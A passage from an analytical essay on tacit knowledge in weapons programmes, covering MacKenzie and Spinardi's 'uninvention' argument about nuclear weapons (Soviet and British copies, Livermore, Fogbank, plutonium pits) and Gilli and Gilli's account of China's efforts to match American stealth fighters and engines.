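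The replacement design depended on the physics of fluids, which most of the team knew less well. Their first attempts were too formal and mathematical. They got most of their physical understanding from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist who could explain the physics with simple, intuitive arguments.

The conversations with Taylor are good evidence of tacit knowledge, but the plutonium surprise is not, because the laboratory lacked a fact about a material that could be stated in one sentence once somebody had measured it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the physicists may have needed only explicit knowledge from other disciplines, such as metallurgy and engineering. They think the history suggests otherwise, but admit that the historians they relied on had not been asking that question. Inventors also face more unknowns than copiers do. The wartime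 project shows how much the bomb required beyond nuclear physics, but it is weaker evidence of how much of that knowledge remained unwritten once the work was done.

### What designers said about judgment

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and at Livermore in California, the second American weapons laboratory. By then designers used computer programs, called codes, that were between 100,000 and a million lines long. The laboratories had always had access to the world's fastest computers, so if codification could replace skill anywhere, it should have done so there.

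The designers thought it had not. One said the codes explained 95 per cent of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. The laboratories adjusted their codes to match the results of nuclear tests, and regarded a prediction as pretty good if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it.

Designers compensated for the limits of their computer codes with what they called judgment, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter. They learned it by working beside senior colleagues. A newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook but found he couldn't, because it was "too dynamic."

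Very few people had this judgment. One interviewee thought there were about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, while another counted about seventy at the two laboratories in the late 1980s. Dennis gives fifty for the height of the Cold War. These counts are informal and depend on who qualifies as a good designer. John Richter, a Los Alamos designer, could claim 42 tested warheads when he retired, according to the Wall Street Journal reporter Fialka in *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*, while China had built and tested 45 in its entire history.

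Designers also relied on one another's judgment. Other designers reviewed every design intensively before it went into production, and senior staff checked how their juniors interpreted the output of the codes. Some of the thousands of parts in a warhead picked up nicks and scratches during manufacture, and discarding or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much, so the factories asked the designers which flaws mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

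An earlier episode suggests what happens when designers have only their codes. In 1958 the United States voluntarily stopped nuclear testing for about three years. Some senior people left, and those who remained came to trust their calculations more. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how badly ageing affected some warheads. They may have lacked data rather than skill, but nobody had noticed the gap.

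The designers had a reason to emphasise judgment, because they claimed it depended on tests and the laboratories were resisting a permanent test ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

A more serious problem is that nearly all of these designers had worked on warheads refined to be as small and light as possible. Such weapons perform badly if anything is slightly wrong. Larger and simpler weapons tolerate larger errors, so the interviews are a poor guide to how much judgment a country needs for its first bomb.

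### The Soviet and British copies

MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for the five best-documented programmes:

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years taken | Close contact with an earlier design team | Set out to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
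| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No evidence of it |

The Soviet team had excellent documents. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, had worked on central parts of the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos and supplied a detailed diagram and description of it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received this material in the second half of 1945. His team was already working on its own bomb but decided it would be safer to copy one that had worked.

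Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the new Soviet design centre. Officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because Soviet scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Most of the trouble came from engineering. The scientists were inexperienced in mass production, and in 1948 the government made a senior mechanical engineer Khariton's deputy. The finished bomb differed only slightly from the American one.

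The documents did help. Los Alamos had pursued several approaches at once because nobody knew which would work, whereas the Soviet Union could safely concentrate on plutonium. The Soviet team repeated the measurements, but this does not prove that the documents were inadequate, because a team working for Stalin with data from spies had good reason to check that data.

The bomb took the Soviet Union about twice as long to copy as the B-29, although both projects had the highest priority. Tupolev had complete aircraft to measure, but Khariton's team had no bomb to examine, and the country had to build a nuclear industry before it had any plutonium.

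More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, in several divisions, and some had played central roles. But the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration, and by agreement they had left their written records behind, so they compiled a working manual from memory. Fuchs remembered the most because of his spying, and he had also taken documents with him. He helped with both the Soviet and the British copies, and worked on the British one in person.

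The British hoped that the manual would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work." They could list the bomb's components and explain clearly how it worked. They knew much less about how to make the components, because no member of the British mission had seen every part of the work at Los Alamos, and their knowledge of plutonium as a metal was sketchy. Production workers, most of them women, had to practise and perfect techniques that often had to be invented first. In 1944 planners had imagined a research establishment with fewer than 400 staff for all of British atomic energy. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. In the last year, staff worked frantically to meet the date set for the test.

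The British also failed to make an exact copy, although they strongly wanted the reassurance of a design that had already worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat this as a sign that the task was closer to reinvention, but the first change was made mainly for safety. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, whereas the British did not want an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon. They planned to finish the assembly in flight, then began to fear an accident during that step. In 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, reluctantly altered the design, and the team changed it again in 1951. A group with perfect knowledge of the American bomb might have done the same.

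Britain was also slower because other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff and because it had less money than the United States to spend on fissile material. Still, former insiders with a manual took two years longer than the original inventors, so working on parts of a large project evidently gives people only some of the skill needed to repeat it.

### Livermore's failures and everyone else's successes

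Every country in the table had to make its own fissile material, which usually took far more people and money than designing the weapon. The American reactor site at Hanford had 45,000 construction workers at its peak. The dates therefore cannot show how long a country would have needed to design and build a bomb if it already had the plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit this and decline to say how many months or years it takes to design a nuclear weapon.

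Livermore is the exception, because it could draw on the national stock. It opened in September 1952 with a core of about forty people from Berkeley, roughly half of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Hardly any had designed a nuclear weapon. Staff with the right clearance could read everything that Los Alamos had written, and Los Alamos gave some technical help. But the two laboratories were on bad terms, which sometimes made it hard to work together in person.

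Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the bomb's tower standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 released less than a tenth of the expected energy, and Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

Livermore was not trying to copy a Los Alamos bomb, so its failures are weaker evidence than Dennis suggests that documents and materials are not enough. It had chosen to do something different from Los Alamos, and its first two bombs used an unusual nuclear fuel in the hope of making a smaller weapon. Experienced designers might have failed with that fuel too. The case would be much stronger if Livermore had tried and failed to reproduce a Los Alamos bomb from the files.

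The first tests in other countries all seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against at least the strong form of their argument. If the skill were very hard to acquire without contact, some newcomers should have failed on their first attempt.

One answer is that those newcomers could not risk a failure. Los Alamos management knew that its plutonium had cost about a billion dollars, so the laboratory spent heavily on trials that used none, to improve the odds of success. A national programme that had waited years for its first fissile material was in much the same position, and had time to find its mistakes before the test. Livermore could take risks because it could get more material from the national stock. On this reading, the newcomers rediscovered the skill during their preparations. Their successes are still evidence that a competent state can do this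 without a teacher. North Korea is a partial exception. It first tested a bomb in 2006, after MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, and the explosion was so small that most outside experts think it fell well short of what the designers intended.

Hydrogen bombs seem to have been easier to reinvent than atomic ones. The Soviet Union, Britain and China each took three to five years to go from a first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb, while the United States took seven. Only France, at eight, was slower. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were also more confident that explicit knowledge was enough to build a hydrogen bomb than an atomic one. An experienced atomic weapons team already had much of the skill it needed, and it knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans at first had not known.

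### Blueprints and equipment for sale

Later programmes were secret, so the evidence is much weaker. US officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had tested. Pakistan apparently still took several years to master one essential part of the weapon. One official reportedly remarked that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try." Dennis cites press reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and he thinks this did little to speed up the programme. If the reports are true, Pakistan had almost everything it needed except the skill. But outsiders don't know when Pakistan first had a usable weapon, so they can't measure the delay.

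Iraq began its nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1970s and bought much of the specialised equipment it wanted from Western companies. It also had computer programs relevant to weapons and a thorough collection of the published literature. Yet it had no bomb in 1991, when defeat in the Gulf War opened the programme to international inspectors. They found at least five unfinished designs, each better than the one before. The design then under consideration was so unstable that one inspector said he would not want to be nearby if it fell off his desk. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite the judgment that a shortage of skilled people was the programme's critical weakness.

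Iraq also had other problems. Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which left it with the harder route of enriching uranium, and foreign authorities intercepted some of its purchases. Without enough fissile material, Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991, however skilled its designers.

Dennis is sceptical about Libya for similar reasons. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for making weapons, but it is unclear who there could have used it. Iran appears to have sought know-how more directly, by bringing in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor.

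### The claim of uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi suppose that all design and production of nuclear weapons stops for a long time, "say, two generations." By then the people with the skill would be dead or long retired, and they would have trained no successors. They argue that any country that wanted nuclear weapons could still develop them, but not simply by copying the surviving weapons, diagrams and instructions. It would have to reinvent them in part.

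Uninvention does not require the world to forget the bomb. MacKenzie compares it to a world without car factories, petrol or roads, where nobody alive has ever driven and everybody is content with other transport. Libraries might still have books on motor mechanics, but in a sense the car would no longer exist as a technology.

MacKenzie and Spinardi give reasons not to exaggerate the effect. Everyone would still know that the bomb is possible, and that knowledge alone encouraged several governments to start. Useful skills would also survive outside weapons laboratories. Engineers in the civil nuclear industry handle fissile materials and study their behavior, and foreign cooperation on nuclear power improved the abilities of South Africa's nuclear engineers before the country built its weapons. Finally, a country might be satisfied with a much cruder bomb. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos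 designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen material could make one, though Teller called this a myth and Taylor later put his name to a more cautious assessment. MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot rule it out.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi do not claim that lost skill alone would make disarmament safe. They also want strict control of fissile materials, and governments that no longer see nuclear weapons as serving their interests. The need to relearn tacit knowledge would slow rearmament and make disarmament more stable. If a country needed years and a large staff to rebuild its arsenal, intelligence agencies would have a better chance of noticing.

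### Designing a bomb from the library

The Nth Country Experiment, which Livermore ran in the 1960s, is some evidence against this argument. The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive using only public sources. A third physicist later replaced one of them. They finished in 1967, and the laboratory judged that their design would probably have worked.

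The experiment suggests that able physicists can produce a workable design for a simple weapon without spending ten years beside a senior designer. This fits the designers' remark that larger and simpler weapons are forgiving. The claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented would therefore be weak if it depended on the world forgetting how to design a basic bomb.

But the experiment, though strong evidence about design, is almost no evidence about manufacture, because the physicists produced only a design on paper. They never handled plutonium or made a component, the kind of work that gave the Soviet and British teams most of their trouble. They could also describe an experiment to the laboratory and have experienced designers calculate the result. An isolated team would have to carry out its own experiments and recognise when one had gone wrong.

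### Forgetting how to make Fogbank

The United States accidentally tested the other half of the claim when it decided to refurbish its W76 warheads, which the US Navy carries on Trident missiles. The warheads contain a classified material code-named Fogbank. American plants had stopped making it after the 1980s, and the refurbishment required a new supply.

Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts* quotes a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the weapons plants, had forgotten how to make Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff with the expertise had retired or left. The work stopped for more than a year while experts searched old records.

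The gap was much shorter than two generations, and it came in a country that had kept its warheads, its laboratories and a very large budget. Skill can evidently disappear faster than MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested, at least for a material that only a few people ever made.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argues instead that the auditors found bad management in the same report, not a general lack of expertise. According to the report, the agency failed to manage the production of Fogbank, one of the programme's highest risks, which led to $69 million in cost overruns. The argument has some merit, since better managers would have kept better records. The gap in the records also fits Cowan, David and Foray's view that whether knowledge is codified depends on cost.

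Better records would not have solved everything. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* reproduces Los Alamos's account of how it recovered the process. The old process depended on a feature that the original workers had not known was important, so they could not have recorded it. This knowledge was tacit in the same way as the knowledge behind the varnish on Stradivari's violins. The new staff identified the feature by investigation, without a teacher.

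Some people cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to design replacement warheads, while Nuclear Watch, which wants eventual disarmament, argues that the recovery shows that existing programmes can keep the American stockpile reliable. As a test of uninvention, the case suggests that a rich country with surviving specimens can recover a lost skill at moderate cost, but it provides little evidence about whether a country could recover hundreds of such skills lost at once.

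### Plutonium components and nuclear tests

The United States has had more trouble with plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado stopped making them in 1989 after serious safety and environmental violations. According to Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, the closure all but forced the government to end production of its newest submarine warhead, and officials estimated that moving the work elsewhere would take at least twelve years.

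Los Alamos made about thirty pits for that warhead from 2007, then stopped again. Congress has since required the capacity to make 80 a year by 2030, a date the NNSA has said it will not meet. In October 2024 the agency announced that Los Alamos had completed the first pit fit for the stockpile under the new programme. This was 35 years after Rocky Flats stopped making them, although the country still had thousands of old pits, its records and people who worked with plutonium every day.

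Much of the 35-year delay had causes other than lost skill. For long periods the government was not trying to produce pits in quantity. The work also needs special buildings that meet stricter safety rules than Rocky Flats did, and Ritchie describes an infrastructure in poor condition after years of neglect. The case shows that stopping production is expensive to reverse, but not how much of the expense comes from inexperienced workers.

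Ritchie's best example is nuclear testing. The last American test was in 1992. From 1993 a presidential directive required the government to remain able to conduct another within 24 to 36 months. The laboratories kept staff at the test site in Nevada, held exercises and maintained a list of retired people to call on. Yet John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote in 2016 that there was essentially no readiness, and that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed." A 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory also concluded that the United States would struggle to meet the deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse.

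This is close to what MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted, and it happened in one generation despite an official policy of preserving the skill. But it is still a prediction by experts. Nobody has tried to resume full testing and failed, and a government that gave the task the highest priority might prove them wrong.

### Whether skill vanishes or changes

In a 2007 reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Los Alamos researcher Benjamin Sims argued that the skill in nuclear weapons work is spread over many specialties and changes over time rather than simply vanishing. This is a fair criticism of MacKenzie and Spinardi's focus on a few dozen designers, although their evidence also includes machinists and production workers. Many specialists have colleagues in other industries, so their skills would survive if weapons work stopped.

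The end of testing supports him in part. Faced with the possible loss of their designers' judgment, the laboratories built a large programme of computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and used it to certify old warheads. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) divides the history of weapons science into a "charismatic", a "routine" and a "virtual" period. In the virtual period, scientists use modern physics to reinterpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been left in filing cabinets, and they have learned skills that the designers of the 1980s did not have.

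It is harder to say whether the new skills are an adequate substitute, because the laboratories no longer conduct the nuclear tests that would settle the question. In 1993 several leading figures at Los Alamos worried that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons. The laboratories had also become more confident in their calculations after 1958, and they were wrong.

Sims's point also suggests a risk for anyone who wants to keep a weapons programme alive. Ritchie cites an American air force officer who counted fifteen specialties that have to work together in a single underground test. If the skill is spread that widely, a programme can keep most of its people and still be unable to produce anything, because losing one specialty can hold up all the others. Losing the ability to make Fogbank, for example, held up the refurbishment of a whole class of warhead.

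Sims and Christopher Henke later described the American simulation programme as a form of repair, and Ritchie builds on this. He treats a weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared ideas about what the weapons are for, which deteriorates unless people continually maintain it. In the 1990s all of these weakened in the United States, even though it intended to remain a nuclear power, and the government had to spend heavily to reverse the decline. Ritchie expects a faster decline in a country that had decided to disarm, because few people would want to pay to stop it.

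Ritchie does not think disarmament could ever be guaranteed to last. A state determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time and cost, would probably succeed, so he places disarmament on a spectrum from easily reversed to very hard to reverse. Dennis reaches much the same conclusion about states without weapons, arguing that a lack of skill delays them. Dennis drew many of his cases from MacKenzie and Spinardi, so his agreement is not independent evidence. Ritchie admits that his own analysis is speculative, since no established nuclear power has ever disarmed.

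The delay would depend on what kind of weapon the state wanted. The Nth Country physicists produced a basic design in about three years, and a simple bomb for an aircraft would be the easiest to recover. A small, powerful warhead that fits on a long-range missile depends on more specialised materials and finer judgment, and the state would also need the missile. Ritchie thinks this would be much harder.

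## China's imitation of American fighter aircraft

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become so complex that a country can no longer save much time or money by copying them. Their main case is China's attempt to match the F-22, the stealth fighter that the United States commissioned in 2005.

### How complexity slows a copier

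Gilli and Gilli think copying is worthwhile only if the copier can easily acquire the skills and facilities it needs, and can get the innovator's know-how before the weapon is out of date. Early in the twentieth century, both conditions often held. During the First World War, car makers could use their existing factories and know-how to move into aircraft production, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a very reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting.

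Weapons have since become far more complicated. Gilli and Gilli count hundreds of components in a combat aircraft of the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35, a newer American stealth fighter, in 2015. From the F-4 to the F-35, the amount of code doubled about every four and a half years. *Exponential System Complexity*, published by the aerospace research body AVSI, gives a doubling time of about four years for aircraft in general.

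More parts create more chances for one part to interfere with another. An aircraft with n parts has

n(n − 1)/2

pairs of parts. With 500 parts there are about 125,000 pairs, and with 300,000 parts about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, so this greatly overstates the number of problems, but engineers cannot always tell in advance which pairs will. As Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, a perfect component may corrode because of the metal in the part next to it.

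The parts counts are rough evidence, however. The B-29, a bomber from the early 1940s, had about 105,000 parts, so the historical figures probably don't follow a single counting rule. Tupolev's team copied it quickly, so a large number of parts does not by itself prevent copying.

Precision probably matters more. On the F-117, the first stealth fighter, three screws that stood less than an eighth of an inch (about 3 millimetres) above the surface spoiled its low visibility to radar. Precision can also depend on equipment. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

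Gilli and Gilli also argue that complexity makes knowledge more tacit. Engineers choose among a vast number of designs, materials and methods, and an experienced one may know that a part will be easy to make without being able to explain why. The knowledge is spread over many people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector could supply only a fraction of what a copier needs. Even the best designers know only part of it. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, who had led some of Lockheed's most famous projects, believed the F-117 would never fly because its shape was inefficient. It flew because software constantly adjusted its controls, and dozens of people had spent more than twenty years developing that kind of software.

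Complexity and tacit skill are different barriers, although they often occur together. Even if all 6,000 engineers wrote down everything they knew, a copier would still need specialists to understand it, machines accurate enough to follow it and years of tests to learn how the parts it made behaved together. Measuring the Q of sapphire, by contrast, required a lot of tacit skill but very few parts.

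### Why an engine does not show how to make it

China's worst difficulties have been with engines. Fighters use turbofans, in which a fan at the front sends some air around the engine's core and the rest into it. In the core, a compressor squeezes the air and burning fuel heats it. The hot gas turns a turbine that drives the fan and compressor, and then flows out the back. Hotter gas gives more thrust from an engine of the same size, and in modern engines the gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades.

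Ordinary metal consists of many small grains, and a hot, fast-spinning turbine blade tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between them. Manufacturers therefore cast each blade from a nickel alloy as a single crystal, which has no such boundaries. They add a coating that keeps out heat, and the engine blows cooler air through fine holes in the blade. Single-crystal alloys came into American fighter engines in the 1970s, as Gilli and Gilli explain in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). The F-22's engine, the F119, is a later development of the same technology. It is powerful enough for the aircraft to supercruise, or fly faster than sound without afterburners, which use up fuel very quickly.

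A copier who cuts up one of these blades can measure the alloy, the crystal and the holes, but cannot see how fast the foundry cooled the mould, how it kept out impurities, how many blades it rejected or how the inspectors recognised a bad one. Boris Malin's team had the same trouble with the American chip that Shokin told them to copy. A variation of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap between a rotating part and its surroundings can also matter, as can impurities in the casting or small differences in the width of the cooling holes. A copied blade could therefore look identical to the original but fail much sooner.

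Even experienced manufacturers struggle to produce new engines. In a lecture on complexity, de Weck (2016), an engineer at MIT, quoted a report on a new Pratt & Whitney engine. The company, which also makes the F119, had invested $10 billion in the new engine over two decades, but trouble with about five of its roughly 800 parts slowed production. Each fan blade was taking about 60 days to make instead of 30.

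Gilli and Gilli write in The Diplomat that a 0.1 per cent probability of engine failure would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that were the chance on each flight, 100 such aircraft, each flying 200 times a year, would average 20 engine failures a year.

### What China had, and what it had built by 2018

China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. It had previously built combat aircraft only to Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s, but it received an unusual amount of outside help. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. It had access to Rolls-Royce turbofans from the 1970s, and Israel helped with radar and fire control in the 1980s. Russia licensed China to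 build its Su-27 fighter, and Russian experts trained Chinese workers to assemble it.

The J-20 entered service in 2017, about twenty years after the project started. The F-22 had also taken about twenty years, so copying did not noticeably speed up the Chinese project, whereas the firms Mansfield studied had typically saved some time. One estimate that Gilli and Gilli cite puts the cost of each J-20 at $100 million to $120 million, compared with $143 million for an F-22. They call this a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, but their figures give 16 to 30 per cent. The estimate is a rough one by outsiders, and it covers the price of an aircraft, not the cost of developing it.

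Gilli and Gilli also considered the J-20 clearly inferior to the F-22. Its sides and rear were easier to detect, and the small extra wings near its nose made it more visible to radar from the front. Chinese media reported problems with its flight control software.

Between 2010 and 2015, China spent about $22 billion developing an engine for its combat aircraft. But the J-20 prototypes flew with Russian engines that could not supercruise, and the first J-20s in service had older Chinese engines that could not either. The engine that China intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and according to an anonymous source, engineers still had not found the main cause in 2018. That November, three of the four J-20s that performed at China's main air show had gone back to Russian engines.

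An older case is better evidence of missing know-how. In 2004 China broke its agreement with Russia and began building its own version of the Su-27. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 for the Su-27's engines, even though China had the Russian aircraft to examine and had worked with Russian instructors. But the cause could have been poor alloys rather than the workers' lack of know-how.

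### Was Germany a fair comparison?

Gilli and Gilli compare China with imperial Germany, which set out to match HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made all earlier ones obsolete. China should have found copying easier, because its economy grew by 3,092 per cent between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's grew by 88 per cent between 1890 and 1916. China also had far more access to foreign technology. The German navy had ignored intelligence about the new ship and obstructed research on the turbines that drove it. Yet Germany matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, against 2.45 per cent of British ones.

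Robert Farley, an American specialist in military technology, objected that the *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. Gilli and Gilli reasonably replied in *The Diplomat* that turbines and fire control were still new to warships in 1906, and that the F-22 also built on earlier aircraft. The comparison has another weakness, because German industry was already very good at much of what a battleship needed. Krupp made excellent armour plate, and the German chemical industry supplied better propellant for the guns. Gilli and Gilli would say that this supports their argument, because civilian skills no longer transfer so easily to weapons. But Germany may simply have had more absorptive capacity than China did.

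In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Farley also criticized Gilli and Gilli for saying little about the arms trade, and argued that export controls and intellectual property law keep China from getting technology it needs. If he is right, law explains some of the delay that Gilli and Gilli attribute to complexity.

Complexity may also be a poor explanation of cost. *Updating Augustine's Law*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2009 finding by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that cars and computer chips improved enormously with almost no growth in cost. These products are complex too, but one difference is that their makers produce them in huge numbers and so get far more practice than a company that builds a few hundred fighters.

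### Does a copy need to be as good as the original?

Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the debate in *Correspondence*, published in *International Security*, the journal that had published Gilli and Gilli's article. Michael Horowitz was one of the scholars Gilli and Gilli had criticised, because he had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. According to a *Book Review* of his earlier work, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argued that a country successfully adopts a military innovation if it has more money and organisational capital than the innovation requires. Both he and Gilli and Gilli treat organisations as an obstacle, but Horowitz was mainly concerned with the armed forces that have to adopt a weapon, and Gilli and Gilli with the companies that have to build it.

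Farley asked whether it matters that China's stealth fighters are inferior, since they are still ahead of those of every country except the United States. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat that second place may be worth little in a contest between aircraft and radar, because a small flaw can reveal the aircraft. They added that stealth had spread slowly. A Soviet physicist explained how to reduce radar reflections in a scientific journal in 1962, yet by 2019 no country except the United States had a fighter equal to the F-22. A weaker rival could choose a cheaper strategy, as Russia may have done by designing its Su-57 for short-range combat. But the J-20 had no cannon and weak engines, so China seemed to be competing where the United States was strongest.

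The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* sets a lower standard. It concludes that Chinese stealth fighters probably don't match American ones on every measure but can still be a serious threat. The right standard depends on how China would use its fighters. A J-20 that has to beat an F-22 in single combat must be nearly as good. In a war close to the Chinese coast, with more aircraft and support from ground-based radar and missiles, a much less capable fighter might be good enough.

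### What has happened since 2018

The clearest change is that China has evidently learned to make stealth fighters in quantity, whereas the Soviet chip industry never managed to mass-produce its best chips. The United States bought fewer than 200 F-22s. In 2023 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research body, expected the J-20 fleet to become larger than that, according to The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter Might Be a Flying 'Paper Tiger'* (2023). Indian Defense News' *China’s Stealth Jet Surge Alarms Pentagon* (2026) puts the number of J-20s built in the hundreds and suggests that China could have 1,000 by 2030 if production continues at the current rate.

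It is less certain how far China has solved its engine problem. TextOre's *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) predicted that the WS-15, a more powerful Chinese engine for the J-20, would enter service around 2025. A growing J-20 fleet does not prove that the WS-15 did, since China had already put the J-20 into service with interim engines. Large numbers of J-20s flying for hundreds of hours between overhauls on the new engine would be strong evidence that China had overcome the barrier Gilli and Gilli emphasised. Even then, it would have taken China decades, since Mauro Gilli told Gady that the country had been working on this type of engine since the 1980s.

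China showed its second stealth fighter, the J-35A, at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, remarked on its resemblance to the F-35, according to Defence Security Asia's *Stolen Wings?* (2025). Honrada (2026), in *US F-35 supply-chain leaks aiding and abetting China’s rival J-35*, argues that espionage and weaknesses in the F-35's supply chain helped China develop the J-35A. Its progress into service is unclear, and Indian Defense News still called it "forthcoming" in March 2026. Its shape is weak evidence of its quality, since the outline is the easiest part to copy and much of an aircraft's stealth depends on its coatings, fasteners and software. 19FortyFive, a defence website, considers American aircraft well ahead in stealth and electronics, and points out that neither of China's stealth fighters has fought a strong opponent.

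Some evidence suggests that access to information has not always led to understanding. Peck (2026) reports in *China studied US stealth aircraft — and learned the wrong lessons* that a US Air Force researcher found that Chinese assessments of American stealth "diverge from technical reality and operational practice." The researcher works for China's main military rival, so the judgment may be partisan, but it is consistent with the Soviet designers' mistake over multilayer circuit boards.

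New prototypes are better evidence of independent ability. According to Indian Defense News, China is flight-testing prototypes of sixth-generation fighters, including the J-36, while the American equivalents are not due in service until the mid-2030s. Chinese engineers cannot take apart an American aircraft that is not yet in service, although they may have stolen plans. Test flights are also an early step, since the J-20 entered service about seven years after its first tests.

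The US Defense Department's latest annual report on China's military, published on 23 December 2025, covers events up to the start of that year. It calls the recent buildup "historic", according to *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025). The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) reports that the Pentagon considers China's hypersonic missile arsenal the best in the world. Copying cannot easily explain this lead. China made conventional ballistic missiles a priority in the early 1990s, while a 1987 treaty prevented the United States and Russia from having land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. However, missiles are not a direct test of Gilli and Gilli's argument, because they regard some missiles as relatively cheap and unsophisticated.

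### Copying or long investment?

China's skill with fighters goes back to the 1950s. According to *China's Fighter Aircraft Development*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, a factory in Shenyang built Soviet MiG fighters that joined the air force in 1956, and a plant in Harbin made engines. National Defense University's *Buy, Build, or Steal* treats this Soviet help as the foundation of the industry. The split with Moscow in 1960 ended China's access to the newest aircraft. More than sixty years passed between the first licensed jets and the J-20, and for much of that time China bought, copied and designed aircraft at the same time.

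As China has gained experience, its military budget has also grown, from $23 billion in 1991 to $228 billion in 2017, adjusted for inflation. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reports a Washington consultancy's estimate that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States.

Stolen designs probably saved China some dead ends by showing which shapes and features had worked, but they do not seem to have spared it the work of learning to make engines. Measuring how much the theft helped would require estimating what China would have built without it, as Glitz and Meyersson did for East Germany, and the public record on fighters is too thin for such an estimate. Long investment, helped by copying, fits the evidence better than copying alone.

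This partly supports Gilli and Gilli, who argued that China could not catch up cheaply or quickly by copying, not that it could never catch up. The J-20's engines support that claim. Their expectation that American superiority would last looks weaker, because a rival willing to spend heavily for decades can gain the experience it could not steal. Chinese engineers are now testing aircraft that have no American counterpart in service, so copying does not seem to have held back their own work as it may have done in East Germany.

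## Chip manufacturing and the movement of engineers

Chip manufacturing, like engine casting, is hard to copy because the finished product shows its design but not how it was made. Courts in Taiwan and South Korea have recorded which chip engineers changed employers and what they took with them. Governments have also kept certain machines out of China, so researchers have some chance of distinguishing a lack of skill from a lack of equipment.

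### Settings for many hundreds of steps

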